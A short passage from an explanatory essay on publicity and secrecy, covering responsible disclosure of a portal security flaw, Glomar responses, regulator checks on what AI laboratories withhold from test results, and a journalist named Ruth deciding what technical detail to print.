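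A detail such as the hole in the Medicare portal may also help both an attacker and his victims. Whoever finds such a flaw should immediately tell the people who can repair it, and should tell the public once it is repaired or if those people fail to act. Sometimes even admitting that a document exists would reveal its contents. American agencies may then refuse to say whether they have it, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The *Publicity* entry finds this acceptable if the public has debated the permitted grounds for secrecy and somebody checks that the agency keeps to them.

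Companies need a similar check, because they have a motive to call an embarrassing fact a dangerous one. A regulator with access to the full test results could tell whether the laboratory had withheld instructions for causing harm or only embarrassing information.

Ruth may sometimes need to leave a technical detail out of her article. A lay person who has learned about AI from books and newspapers can almost always tell her sister everything she knows.
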